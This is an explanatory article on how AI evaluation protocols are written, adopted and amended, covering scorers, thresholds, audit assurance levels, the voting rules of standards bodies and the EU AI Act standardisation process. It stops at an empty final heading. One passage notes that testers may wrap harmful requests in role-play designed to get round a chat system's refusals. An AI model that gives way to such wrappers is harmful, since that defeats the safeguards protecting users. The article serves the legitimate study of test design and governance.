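# Who approves AI evaluation protocols, and how they are changed

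## What an evaluation protocol contains and what its acceptance means

An evaluation protocol is the written set of rules for a test of an AI system. It sets the tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, the scoring, the pass mark and the contents of the report. Developers cite test results when they release a model, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and lawmakers have begun to require testing in regulations such as the European Union's AI Act. When a release, a certificate or a legal duty depends on a result, whoever can write or change the protocol has some power over the outcome. Standards bodies, industry groups, companies and government institutes each have their own procedures for writing and changing protocols.

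Definitions of an evaluation protocol differ more in wording than in substance. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a ten-member network of government AI institutes), defines the protocol as covering which items the test includes, how the tester formats prompts and queries the model, and how the outputs are scored. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make things, sorts the choices into four groups: the task set, the metrics with their acceptance thresholds, the run configuration, and the analysis plan.

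### A small test, taken apart

An evaluation might measure how often a chat system helps with requests it should refuse, using a task set of 100 harmful requests. Somebody chooses those requests, and a list of crude ones will give a different result from a list of subtle ones.

A protocol also specifies how the tester accesses and prompts the system. The tester may use the public product with its filters on, or a developer's interface with the filters off, and may send each request plainly or wrap it in a role-play designed to get round refusals. The International Network's guide calls for evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. The guide covers automated tests of capability and excludes refusal tests, but the setting matters at least as much for those. It also calls for identical scoring across systems, but allows prompts to vary when the aim is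 to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do.

The protocol also needs a number of attempts per request, a scorer and a threshold. The scorer may be a person, a simple program or another language model working from a written rubric, usually called a judge model. The threshold defines a passing rate, such as unsafe answers to at most 10% of requests. The last part of the protocol is the report. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, a developer states the performance bar and whether it registered the bar in advance, how many test items it used and whether they were the full set, who wrote the answer key, and how uncertain the result is across repeated runs.

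The numbers in this example are invented. The system responds once to each of the 100 requests. It refuses 80, discusses the subject in general terms in 14 cases, and gives instructions that somebody could follow in 6. These 100 responses are the same in every row below.

| Change to the protocol | What the scorer counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any answer that engages with the request | 20% | At most 10% | Fail |
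| Scorer only | Usable instructions | 6% | At most 10% | Pass |
| Threshold only | Any answer that engages with the request | 20% | At most 25% | Pass |

Sending each request more than once can turn the pass into a fail. Suppose the tester keeps the narrower scorer but sends each request five times, and counts a request as unsafe if any of the five answers is. If every request has an independent 6% chance of an unsafe answer on each try, the expected rate is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%, and the system fails. If the same 6 requests always get unsafe answers and the other 94 never do, the rate stays at 6%. A real system's rate would fall somewhere between the two. The analysis plan can also change the result. Six unsafe answers out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%, so a system that passes on the plain rate would fail if the protocol required the whole interval to be under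 10%.

Real scorers differ by more than the invented ones. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) took five published safety benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI providers, and used each benchmark's scorer to score 13 open models' answers to every benchmark's prompts. Every scorer received the same answers, so any gap between scorers on a given set of prompts comes from the scoring alone. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the unsafe rate was 97% with its own scorer and about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% with the other four. The scorer that gave 97% treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the one that gave 12% requires specific harmful detail. Even without the 97%, the highest rate is nearly four times the lowest.

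It is less certain whether scorers generally matter more than prompts. Swapping the scorer changed the unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but only for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Models at the safe and unsafe ends of the ranking mostly kept their places, but those in the middle moved, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine positions. If a pass mark were set near the middle of the ranking, whether some systems passed would therefore depend largely on the choice of scorer.

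### Who does what

A protocol is used within an assurance regime, which is the set of bodies, rules and checks through which others come to rely on a claim about an AI system. One body adopts the protocol by deciding that it counts. A steward maintains the text, data and code and publishes new versions. A tester runs the test. The developer built the system and usually controls access to it. Others, such as regulators, customers, insurers and the public, rely on the result but seldom see the system's answers that were scored.

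An organisation may share a role with others or hold several roles itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme in July 2026. The programme scores models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST supplies the datasets, metrics and scoring methods, as CDO Magazine reported, and participants must accept the programme's rules. NIST is therefore both the adopting body and the steward, and it also does much of the tester's job.

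A developer that tests its own models under its own safety policy can hold every role except that of the outsider who relies on the result. Some companies ask outsiders to review their protocols, though this review can be limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of ratings of company safety policies, scores one company 25% on this point because it promised to seek outside input only where it considered this appropriate. The raters wanted the company to name organisations that would validate the methods.

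Contracts can also determine who may test an AI system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that was about to license an AI product when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, but under the original terms it would have had to rely on a claim it had no right to check.

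### What outside audits add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the fullest account of what a separate tester should provide. Under its definition of frontier AI auditing, independent auditors rigorously check what leading developers claim about safety and security, and also judge how well the companies' systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. For both tasks, the auditors need deep and secure access to information that is not public. The access matters most because an outsider with only the public product cannot tell whether the tested version matches the deployed one, or whether the company left out a bad result.

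How much an audit can be trusted depends on what the auditor had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues grade this in four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Typical length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; concealment |
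| 2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
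| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

The authors estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year, but they consider all these figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered level 1 feasible, expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. By September, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outside testers were still working mostly through external interfaces before deployment, though the heads of frontier companies had recently committed to hosting evaluators and giving them access similar to an employee's.

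All this is a proposal, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, who works for AVERI, has a stake in it. AVERI is an institute set up to promote such audits, though Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that conducting them is not its main aim. The paper's many authors do not necessarily all agree with every claim in it.

An assurance level measures confidence in a finding, not the quality of the test. A level 4 audit of the invented chat system could establish beyond reasonable doubt that its unsafe rate was 20%, and so below 25%, even if the test was a poor one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria fixed in advance, but acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and pass criteria, so that they do more than confirm a method the company picked. These two aims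 are in tension, because the more freedom auditors have, the less an evaluation depends on the judgement of the body that adopts the protocol. Part of their answer is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Three sources of acceptance

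A protocol is accepted when a body with authority in an assurance regime has adopted it under the body's own rules. The phrase "governance-accepted" describes that status, but it is not an established term and does not indicate how good the test is.

A protocol can gain acceptance through legal effect, when a law or binding instruction attaches consequences to following it. Harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of EU laws, are the clearest case. Often, though, the law requires a test without specifying the protocol. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 US government memorandum that requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use. Similarly, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell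 object that such frameworks rarely specify what counts as valid evidence, which leaves developers wide discretion over prompts, scorers and thresholds.

Members of a consortium can also agree among themselves to accept a protocol. The agreement commits them as far as their rules provide, and outsiders follow if customers or competitors give them a reason to. A company's own commitment depends on the fewest parties, since the company makes the promise and usually interprets it. In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would "red team" their models, or attack them to find flaws. As Ho and colleagues point out, the commitments didn't define the term, so a company could keep its promise with almost any adversarial test. One audit may draw on several of these sources. Brundage and colleagues, for example, would let auditors measure a company against the law, industry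 practice or its own policies.

### Adopting, freezing and amending

A body adopts a protocol by giving a specific version a defined status from a set date. The body's own rules determine how many votes adoption requires. Publishing a protocol does not by itself adopt it, even when the publisher is a government body. For example, in January 2026 NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. Its practices are voluntary, so testers need not follow them unless a contract, a law or a consortium has made them binding.

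A freeze is a period or version in which nobody may change the protocol except, in some cases, to correct errors. Its main use is to stop people from choosing the rule after seeing the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting AI tests, includes a step in which evaluators publicly register their methods, decision criteria and allowed deviations before the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a stricter form, in which evaluators review and approve the experiments and even draft reports before they start setting up the model for testing. Methods of freezing range from a version number to a sealed test set, and they do not all prevent changes to the same things.

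An amendment is a change to an adopted protocol made under its rules of change. Some amendments are unavoidable. A judge model that could distinguish between last year's answers may fail to do so with this year's, and formal standards take years to revise while AI systems change within months. The International Network's guide suggests software-style version numbers, with a major version for a significant change of design, a minor version for additions and adjustments, and a patch for bug fixes. In the invented test, correcting a misprinted request would be a patch, adding twenty requests a minor version, and replacing the scorer a major version. Readers can then see from the version numbers that they shouldn't compare a 6% under one scorer with a 6% under another. The numbering scheme does not specify who may decide to replace the scorer.

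### Rules about the test and rules about changing it

The rules for changing a protocol are separate from the rules for running the test. "At most 10% of answers may be unsafe" is a rule for the tester. "Two thirds of the members must agree to alter the 10%, and the change takes effect after ninety days" is a rule for whoever governs the protocol. People who compare protocols tend to look at the test rules because those decide today's result, but a strict threshold offers little protection if the developer can raise it to 25% the night before a release. However, strict rules for changes can also keep a poor scorer in place long after everyone has noticed the problem.

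It is not always clear from a protocol's text which clauses specify the test and which govern changes to it. For example, a clause that names "the latest version" of a commercial judge model as the scorer also lets the model's vendor alter the test without anyone's approval. The rules for changing a protocol can also be changed. If a simple majority may amend the clause that requires a two-thirds vote, a simple majority can remove that requirement at any time.

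## How votes on a protocol are counted

Most bodies that adopt or amend a protocol vote at some point, and the counting rule can decide the outcome when opinion is divided. Under a simple majority, a proposal passes if more than half of the votes support it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds. With n voters of equal weight and a required share q, a proposal needs ⌈qn⌉ votes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop the proposal, is n − ⌈qn⌉ + 1. For 12 voters and a two-thirds rule, 8 votes pass a proposal and 5 block it. For a simple majority with an even number of voters, ⌈qn⌉ is one vote too low, because half of 12 is 6 but "more than half" is 7.

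These figures depend on who is counted in n. Some bodies count every member, others only the votes cast, and many add a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for the vote to be valid. If a body of 12 has a quorum of 7 and decides by a simple majority of votes cast, 4 members can adopt a protocol for all 12. A quorum can also let opponents block a proposal by not voting. If the quorum is 8, and 7 members support a proposal that 5 oppose, the 5 can invalidate the vote by staying away. Under the rules in CEN-CENELEC (2024), when the general assembly of CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, decides by correspondence, two thirds of the members must take part, and a single negative vote sends the matter to the next meeting.

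In a weighted vote, some voters' votes count for more than others', often because those voters represent more people. Under a double majority rule, a proposal must pass two tests, for instance winning a majority of countries and a majority of their combined population. A veto lets one voter block a proposal however the others vote, and a unanimity rule gives every voter a veto.

ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations, define consensus in their joint rulebook as general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee's chair judges whether consensus has been reached. A sustained objection has to be heard and addressed in good faith, but it is not a veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote may settle the matter.

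Lazy consensus adopts a proposal unless someone objects by a deadline. In ISO/IEC's version, the secretariat may propose moving a committee draft to the next stage after a round of comments, and the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting only if two or more participating members disagree within eight weeks. Silence therefore counts as approval, whereas an abstention in a formal ISO/IEC vote is not counted. In a committee of 30, a draft can move forward even if only 5 members read it.

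### Twelve voters and a bloc of five

Suppose 12 members vote on a proposal, and each independently approves with probability 0.7. On average, 8.4 vote yes. The chance of at least m yes votes is the sum of C(12, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹²⁻ᵏ for k from m to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the 12 voters. Now suppose five members vote as a bloc, all yes with probability 0.7 or all no with probability 0.3, while the other seven still decide independently.

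| Votes needed | Blocking minority | Passes, 12 independent voters | Passes, with a bloc of five | Passes if the bloc votes yes | Passes if the bloc votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 88% | 72% | 99.6% | 8% |
| 8 | 5 | 72% | 68% | 97% | 0% |
| 9 | 4 | 49% | 61% | 87% | 0% |

If members vote independently, raising the threshold from 7 to 9 cuts the chance of passing from 88% to 49%, even though support for the proposal hasn't changed. The bloc narrows that gap. It lowers the chance of passing at 7 and raises it at 9, because five votes that move together make a total close to the average less likely. More importantly, the outcome now depends on the bloc's decision. The bloc has a veto at a threshold of 8 or 9, and at 7 a proposal it opposes can pass only if all seven other members vote for it.

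The nominal threshold in a rulebook doesn't fully explain how a vote works. A two-thirds rule works quite differently when twelve seats represent twelve opinions than when they represent only eight.

### Europe's double majorities

CENELEC and CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, write many of the standards that support EU law. Their members are national standards bodies, and both require a double majority to approve European Standards. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a CEN standard needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and at least 71% of the weighted votes. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

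The second test gives large countries more power in CEN than in CENELEC. CEN uses actual population, so Germany, with 83.5 million people, outweighs Iceland by about 206 to 1. CENELEC gives Germany 29 points and Iceland 3.

A draft can therefore win 80% of the votes and still fail in CEN. Suppose 30 of the 34 members vote, while Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Serbia abstain. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg vote against, and the other 24 vote in favour. That is 80% of the votes, well above the 55% needed. But by CEN's population figures for 2026, those 24 countries have only 216 million of the 458 million people in the voting countries, or 47%, so the draft fails the population test.

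CEN would then recount only the votes of its "Blue-type" members, which CEN-CENELEC define in Part 1 of the regulations as those from the European Economic Area. The 29 Blue-type members come from the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Red-type members come from countries that are candidates for EU membership or that belong to the European Free Trade Association but not the Economic Area, such as Switzerland. Yellow-type members, currently only the United Kingdom, have an agreement with the EU and rules compatible with the single market. In the example, 23 of the 29 Blue-type members vote in favour, but they again represent only 47% of the population, so the draft fails for good.

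CEN and CENELEC always make both counts for standards the European Commission has requested. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* attributes this rule to a 2022 EU regulation that changed the law on standardisation. The extra count changes the result in only one of the four possible cases.

| All members | Blue-type members | Ordinary standard | Standard the Commission requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Adopted | Adopted |
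| Pass | Fail | Adopted | Goes to the technical board; without consensus there, Blue-type members decide by weighted vote |
| Fail | Pass | Adopted | Adopted |
| Fail | Fail | Rejected | Rejected |

In the third row, the standard binds the Blue-type members, but it binds other members only if they voted for it. Members outside the Economic Area therefore cannot block a standard by themselves, whether it is requested or ordinary. They can pass an ordinary standard over the opposition of the Blue-type members, but not a requested one.

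Three countries voting against a draft can produce the case in the second row. Suppose all 34 members vote, and only Germany, France and Austria vote against. The other 31 have 74% of the total population, so an ordinary standard passes and binds all members. Among Blue-type members, 26 of 29 vote for the draft, but those 26 have 64.7% of the group's population, just under the 65% it needs. If the Commission had requested this standard, it would be pending. The committee that drafted it would have two weeks to discuss it, and the technical board, where each member has a delegate, would take it up within the following two weeks. If no member changed its vote, the draft would fail the final weighted vote.

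In CENELEC the same three opponents would lose, because they hold only 68 of the 333 Blue-type points, which leaves 80% in favour. Adding Italy would bring them to 97 points and reduce the share in favour to 70.9%, just enough to block. The difference matters for subjects that CEN and CENELEC handle in a joint committee. Each joint draft has a lead organisation, which runs the vote under its own rules. The lead is normally the organisation that holds the committee's secretariat, but the joint committee can switch it for a particular draft by simple majority. The regulations allow a switch if the committee thinks the content belongs with the other organisation, not to improve the draft's chances, but the switch still lets a simple majority choose which supermajority the draft needs.

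### ISO/IEC and MLPerf

The rulebook that defines consensus for ISO/IEC also governs their formal votes. It has applied to both organisations since 5 October 2026, the date ISO (2026) announced in May. ISO/IEC approve a draft international standard if two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Participating members are the national bodies that have signed up to work actively on the committee. Other national bodies may also vote, but their votes count only towards the one-quarter limit.

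The cap on negative votes is usually stricter than the two-thirds test. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour meet the two-thirds test, but the draft fails because the 10 votes against are a third of the total, and the cap is a quarter. It would need 23 votes in favour. If ten other national bodies also voted in favour, the draft would pass with the original 20 to 10 split, because 10 negatives out of 40 is exactly a quarter. Approvals from other national bodies can therefore lower the share of participating members needed from three quarters to as little as two thirds.

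ISO/IEC also discard any negative vote that comes without technical comments. A draft with 22 votes for and 8 against fails, because 8 out of 30 is 26.7%, above the 25% limit. If one of the eight objectors gave no technical reason, the count becomes 22 to 7, or 24.1% against, and the draft passes. Only opponents have to explain their votes, so it is harder for a national body with doubts but few experts to block a draft.

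According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), ISO's technical management board ruled in 2026 that when several committees write a standard together, only the participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds test. The choice of lead committee therefore affects who can stop a draft, as it does in CEN and CENELEC.

MLPerf is a family of speed benchmarks for AI hardware and software run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Under its rules as of May 2024, each organisation that submits results has one vote on disputes in that round, and a parent company and its subsidiaries share a single vote. The committee first seeks what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, it decides between two options by simple majority. A non-submitting chair breaks a tie, and if no chair is able and willing to vote, a random number generator breaks it.

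MLPerf uses a Condorcet poll when there are three or more options, comparing them in pairs. Suppose nine submitters must decide whether to settle an objection by accepting the result, asking for a small fix or demanding a full rerun. Four rank the options rerun, fix, accept; three rank them accept, fix, rerun; and two rank them fix, accept, rerun. The rerun would win on first choices alone, with four votes. In pairs, the fix beats the rerun 5 to 4 and acceptance 6 to 3, so it wins although only two submitters put it first. If no option beats all the others, MLPerf picks the one whose worst defeat is smallest.

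Two thirds of the submitters, rounded up, can vote to depart from the rules altogether or to exclude a submission that conflicts with the benchmark's purpose. Rounding makes this stricter in small rounds. With 5 submitters, for example, 4 votes are needed, or 80%. The wording is unclear on whether submitters who miss the meeting count. If 9 of 12 submitters are present, the threshold is 8 votes if absent submitters count and 6 if they don't. Because interpreting an existing rule needs only half the votes, a majority that falls short of two thirds has a reason to present what it wants as an interpretation rather than a departure.

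### What a higher threshold protects

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the standard economic account of voting thresholds, which weighs two kinds of cost to each member of a group. External costs are the harms a member suffers from other people's decisions. They fall as the required majority rises, and reach zero under unanimity, because any member can then veto a harmful decision. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required majority, and steeply near unanimity, when each remaining hold-out can demand something in return for consent. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs, so it can differ from one kind of decision to another, and the argument gives no special reason to choose 50%.

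For a protocol, this suggests a low bar for fixing a misprinted request and a high one for raising the permitted rate of unsafe answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes a similar distinction. Amending its main text requires a consensus of the executive council, a rule meant to protect against short-term pressure to relax thresholds. The details of categories and restrictions can change much faster, subject to later review. The weak point is the division between the two, because a number gets the stronger protection only if it is in the main text.

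We can illustrate the drawback of this protection by assuming that each of the twelve voters approves a sound correction with probability 0.7 and a hostile change, one that weakens the test for somebody's benefit, with probability 0.3. The last column of the next table adds a bloc of five members who are certain to support the hostile change.

| Votes needed | Sound correction passes | Hostile change passes, no bloc | Hostile change passes, bloc of five behind it |
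|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 3.9% | 67% |
| 8 | 72% | 0.9% | 35% |
| 9 | 49% | 0.2% | 13% |

Without a bloc, a supermajority seems hard to justify. Raising the threshold from 7 votes to 9 stops about 4 in every 100 hostile changes proposed, but also blocks 39 in every 100 sound corrections. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if a hostile change does more than ten times as much harm as a lost correction. When a committed bloc backs the hostile changes, raising the threshold stops 54 in every 100, which makes it worthwhile even if a hostile change does somewhat less harm than a lost correction. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison suggests that the case for supermajorities depends heavily on whether members vote together, and is weaker for a body of independent experts.

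A bloc can also use the same threshold to block a correction, and five votes are enough when the threshold is 8 or 9. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), a study of parties that maintain a common decision model while keeping their own data private, found both problems in simulation. Under a two-of-three majority, an edit that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each passed its own in turn, and the model alternated between them. Requiring unanimity stopped this but let a mistaken party block a correct fix, which happened in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases with noisy data.

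Unanimity also let bad edits through. One edit only added an exception for a single reading at a single temperature. It passed every vote because it damaged nobody's records, though it contained nothing true about the wider problem. A unanimous vote was only as good as the parties' combined data. In the study, the conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an independent test house had re-measured the disputed cases. But this success was built in, because the simulation used the true answers as the re-measurements, and a real test house would make errors.

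The swinging model has a counterpart in voting theory. Suppose 12 members choose among three scorers, A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C; four rank them B, C, A; and four rank them C, A, B. Then 8 members prefer A to B, 8 prefer B to C, and 8 prefer C to A. Whichever scorer the committee adopts, including any replacement, a majority prefers a different one.

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff worked out how large a majority is needed to prevent such circles in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988). In their model, every voter has an ideal position and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. The model assumes that the ideal positions roughly form a single hump over the range of possible positions, rather than separate clusters. Then no challenger can win 64% of the votes against the average of all the ideal positions. If voters are spread evenly and the proposal has d independent dimensions, such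 as strictness and cost, a challenger can win at most 1 − (d/(d+1))ᵈ of the votes, which is 50% for one dimension, 56% for two and 58% for three. This limit never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, however many dimensions there are.

CEN's 65% and the two-thirds rules of ISO/IEC and MLPerf are just above this line, but that offers little reassurance. The circle of three scorers survives a two-thirds rule, since 8 out of 12 is exactly two thirds. The 12 members form three separate camps, a case the theorem excludes, and a committee of developers, auditors and customers may well be closer to three camps than to a single cluster of opinion. A threshold of 9 would end the circle, but only because the committee would then keep whichever scorer it adopted first.

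Requiring a supermajority to change a protocol protects the existing one, good or bad, and does the most damage when a protocol is easier to adopt than to change. If 7 of 12 members can adopt a protocol but 8 must agree to change it, a narrow and temporary majority can install a poor scorer that the same 7 members cannot later remove. Requiring the same supermajority for adoption would avoid this, but could leave the body without a protocol for a long time. Because AI tests go out of date quickly, a threshold that suits a standard for plugs and sockets may be too high for an AI benchmark.

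### Named approvers or k of n

Weighted votes and supermajorities are both meant to give important parties enough power to keep them in the system without letting any of them stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two ways of doing this for a harder case than a benchmark. In this hypothetical case, AI chips have a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules on what the chip may compute, and someone has to sign each update to those rules.

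One arrangement requires every approver on a short list to sign, and the approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. Another requires k out of n votes for an update, and states may hold different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie think the second would tend to turn into the first. A supermajority could write rules that slow down the kind of chip mainly used by one country, so every major state would bargain for enough votes to block an update alone. They put that number at n − k, but it is n − k + 1. With 12 votes and 8 needed, 4 votes against still leave 8 in favour, so a state needs 5 to block an update. If the threshold is 9 and three states hold 4 votes each, each has a veto, and the k-of-n system is the same as a list of three named approvers.

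Vetoes guard against abuse, but they make new restrictions hard to agree on. Aarne and Petrie point out that vetoes effectively let the most risk-tolerant approver set everyone's level of caution, and that adding approvers tends to make the system slower and more permissive. A k-of-n vote can overrule that approver. Some states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they wanted a check on concentrated power and did not know which of them would be in the minority.

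The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the approvers can't agree. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update expires, for example after three months, and a chip without a valid update locks down. If an approver refused to sign a new update, everyone's chips would therefore lock down instead of continuing under the old rules, and the approver most willing to accept that would gain the bargaining power. To prevent this, the design lets a smaller group, such as a majority of approvers, extend the current rules.

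Deciding how many approvers must sign an extension raises the same problem. If one signature is enough, an approver can publicly agree to a stricter update and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback set of basic rules that would always permit small computations, so that a lapse would do less harm, but they expect this to be technically very hard in early versions.

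An evaluation protocol could have an expiry date too. If certification stops when the protocol expires, developers who need certificates have a reason to accept a stricter version. Those who prefer the old protocol need only a blocking minority to keep it if it stays in force until a new one is approved.

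## How the EU adopts standards for testing and managing AI

When a European standard supports an EU law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks for it before the formal process starts. CEN or CENELEC, both private associations, then writes the standard and puts it to a double majority vote. After the vote, the Commission decides whether the standard will have legal effect.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to manage risks, govern their data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but it leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A provider may choose its own method and justify it. If it follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that public authorities then have to prove that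 the system does not comply.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, is the first AI Act standard to complete the procedure.

| Step | Who decides | Who can stop it | Legal effect | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | A qualified majority of national representatives; CEN and CENELEC, by refusing | Sets the subjects and a deadline | May 2023, replaced June 2025 |
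| Project approval and drafting | Joint committee JTC 21 and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC | Either board, at approval | None | Draft dated October 2025 |
| Public enquiry, 12 weeks | National members of the lead organisation | A blocking minority of those members | None | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote, 8 weeks | The same national members | A blocking minority of those members | Members must adopt the text as a national standard | Closed 11 June 2026; published July 2026 |
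| Assessment and citation | Commission | Commission, on its own assessment or after an objection | Presumption of conformity | 14 October 2026 |

### The Commission's request

The Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. In June 2025 it issued M/613, partly to match the Act's final text and partly because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. M/613, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), repeals and replaces the earlier request, although CEN and CENELEC call it an amendment. Both requests cover the same ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management.

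National representatives vote on a draft request in a committee, where a qualified majority can block it. CEN and CENELEC then have a month to accept or refuse it. If they had refused M/613, an earlier request would have stayed in force. The decision cites that earlier request by a 2019 number, apparently a mistake for its 2023 number.

Only a standard that answers a Commission request can become a harmonised standard. In its request for AI standards, M/613, the Commission asks for testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable", which leaves the drafters some room to decide which standards will contain a test. The Commission also tells them not to build on ISO or IEC standards that are incompatible with the Act. For this reason it asked for a new standard, EN 18286, instead of using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI whose goals and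 definitions it considered did not match the Act's.

The deadline in M/613 was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request. CEN and CENELEC could not have met it by the normal route, because an enquiry and a formal vote take 20 weeks in total and no AI Act draft had yet entered enquiry. They had already missed the original deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Missing a deadline is one of the conditions that allow the Commission to write technical rules itself.

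### Drafting and voting

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in 2021 to draft AI standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Under CEN's rules for joint committees, JTC 21 decides by simple majority with one vote per country, so Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. Population matters only in the later votes, so a majority made up of small countries can decide what a draft contains but cannot get it adopted without larger ones.

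JTC 21 needs the approval of both technical boards to start a new project. If the vote fails in either board, the project is on hold until the boards reach a final decision. After an eight-week consultation, JTC 21 can decide on its own to take over a published standard from the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, or to develop a standard in parallel with that committee.

Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the text. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), the Commission also appoints independent consultants to check the annex that links the standard's clauses to articles of the law. The drafters can therefore learn of a likely refusal while they can still change the text. Outsiders see less of this stage, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency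 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November to be more open.

When a draft is ready, the lead organisation opens the public enquiry. Each national member consults its own committees and interested parties, then votes on whether the draft is acceptable as it stands. Anyone in a member country may comment, even if they don't belong to the national standards body (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). But commenters have no vote and depend on their national body to argue their case.

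JTC 21 normally works through the comments and revises the draft, and the national members then vote on the final text. CEN led the work on EN 18286, so CEN's double majority rule applied. If a formal vote fails, JTC 21 recommends what to do next and the two technical boards decide. If it succeeds, each national member must adopt the text unchanged as a national standard. Companies can then use the standard, but it does not yet give them a presumption of conformity.

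The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, which fits the October date on the draft. CEN's catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), gives 11 June 2026 as the close of the formal vote, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also places the approval in June. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, probably referring to the formal ratification. CEN and CENELEC announced the publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

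### The shortcut of October 2025

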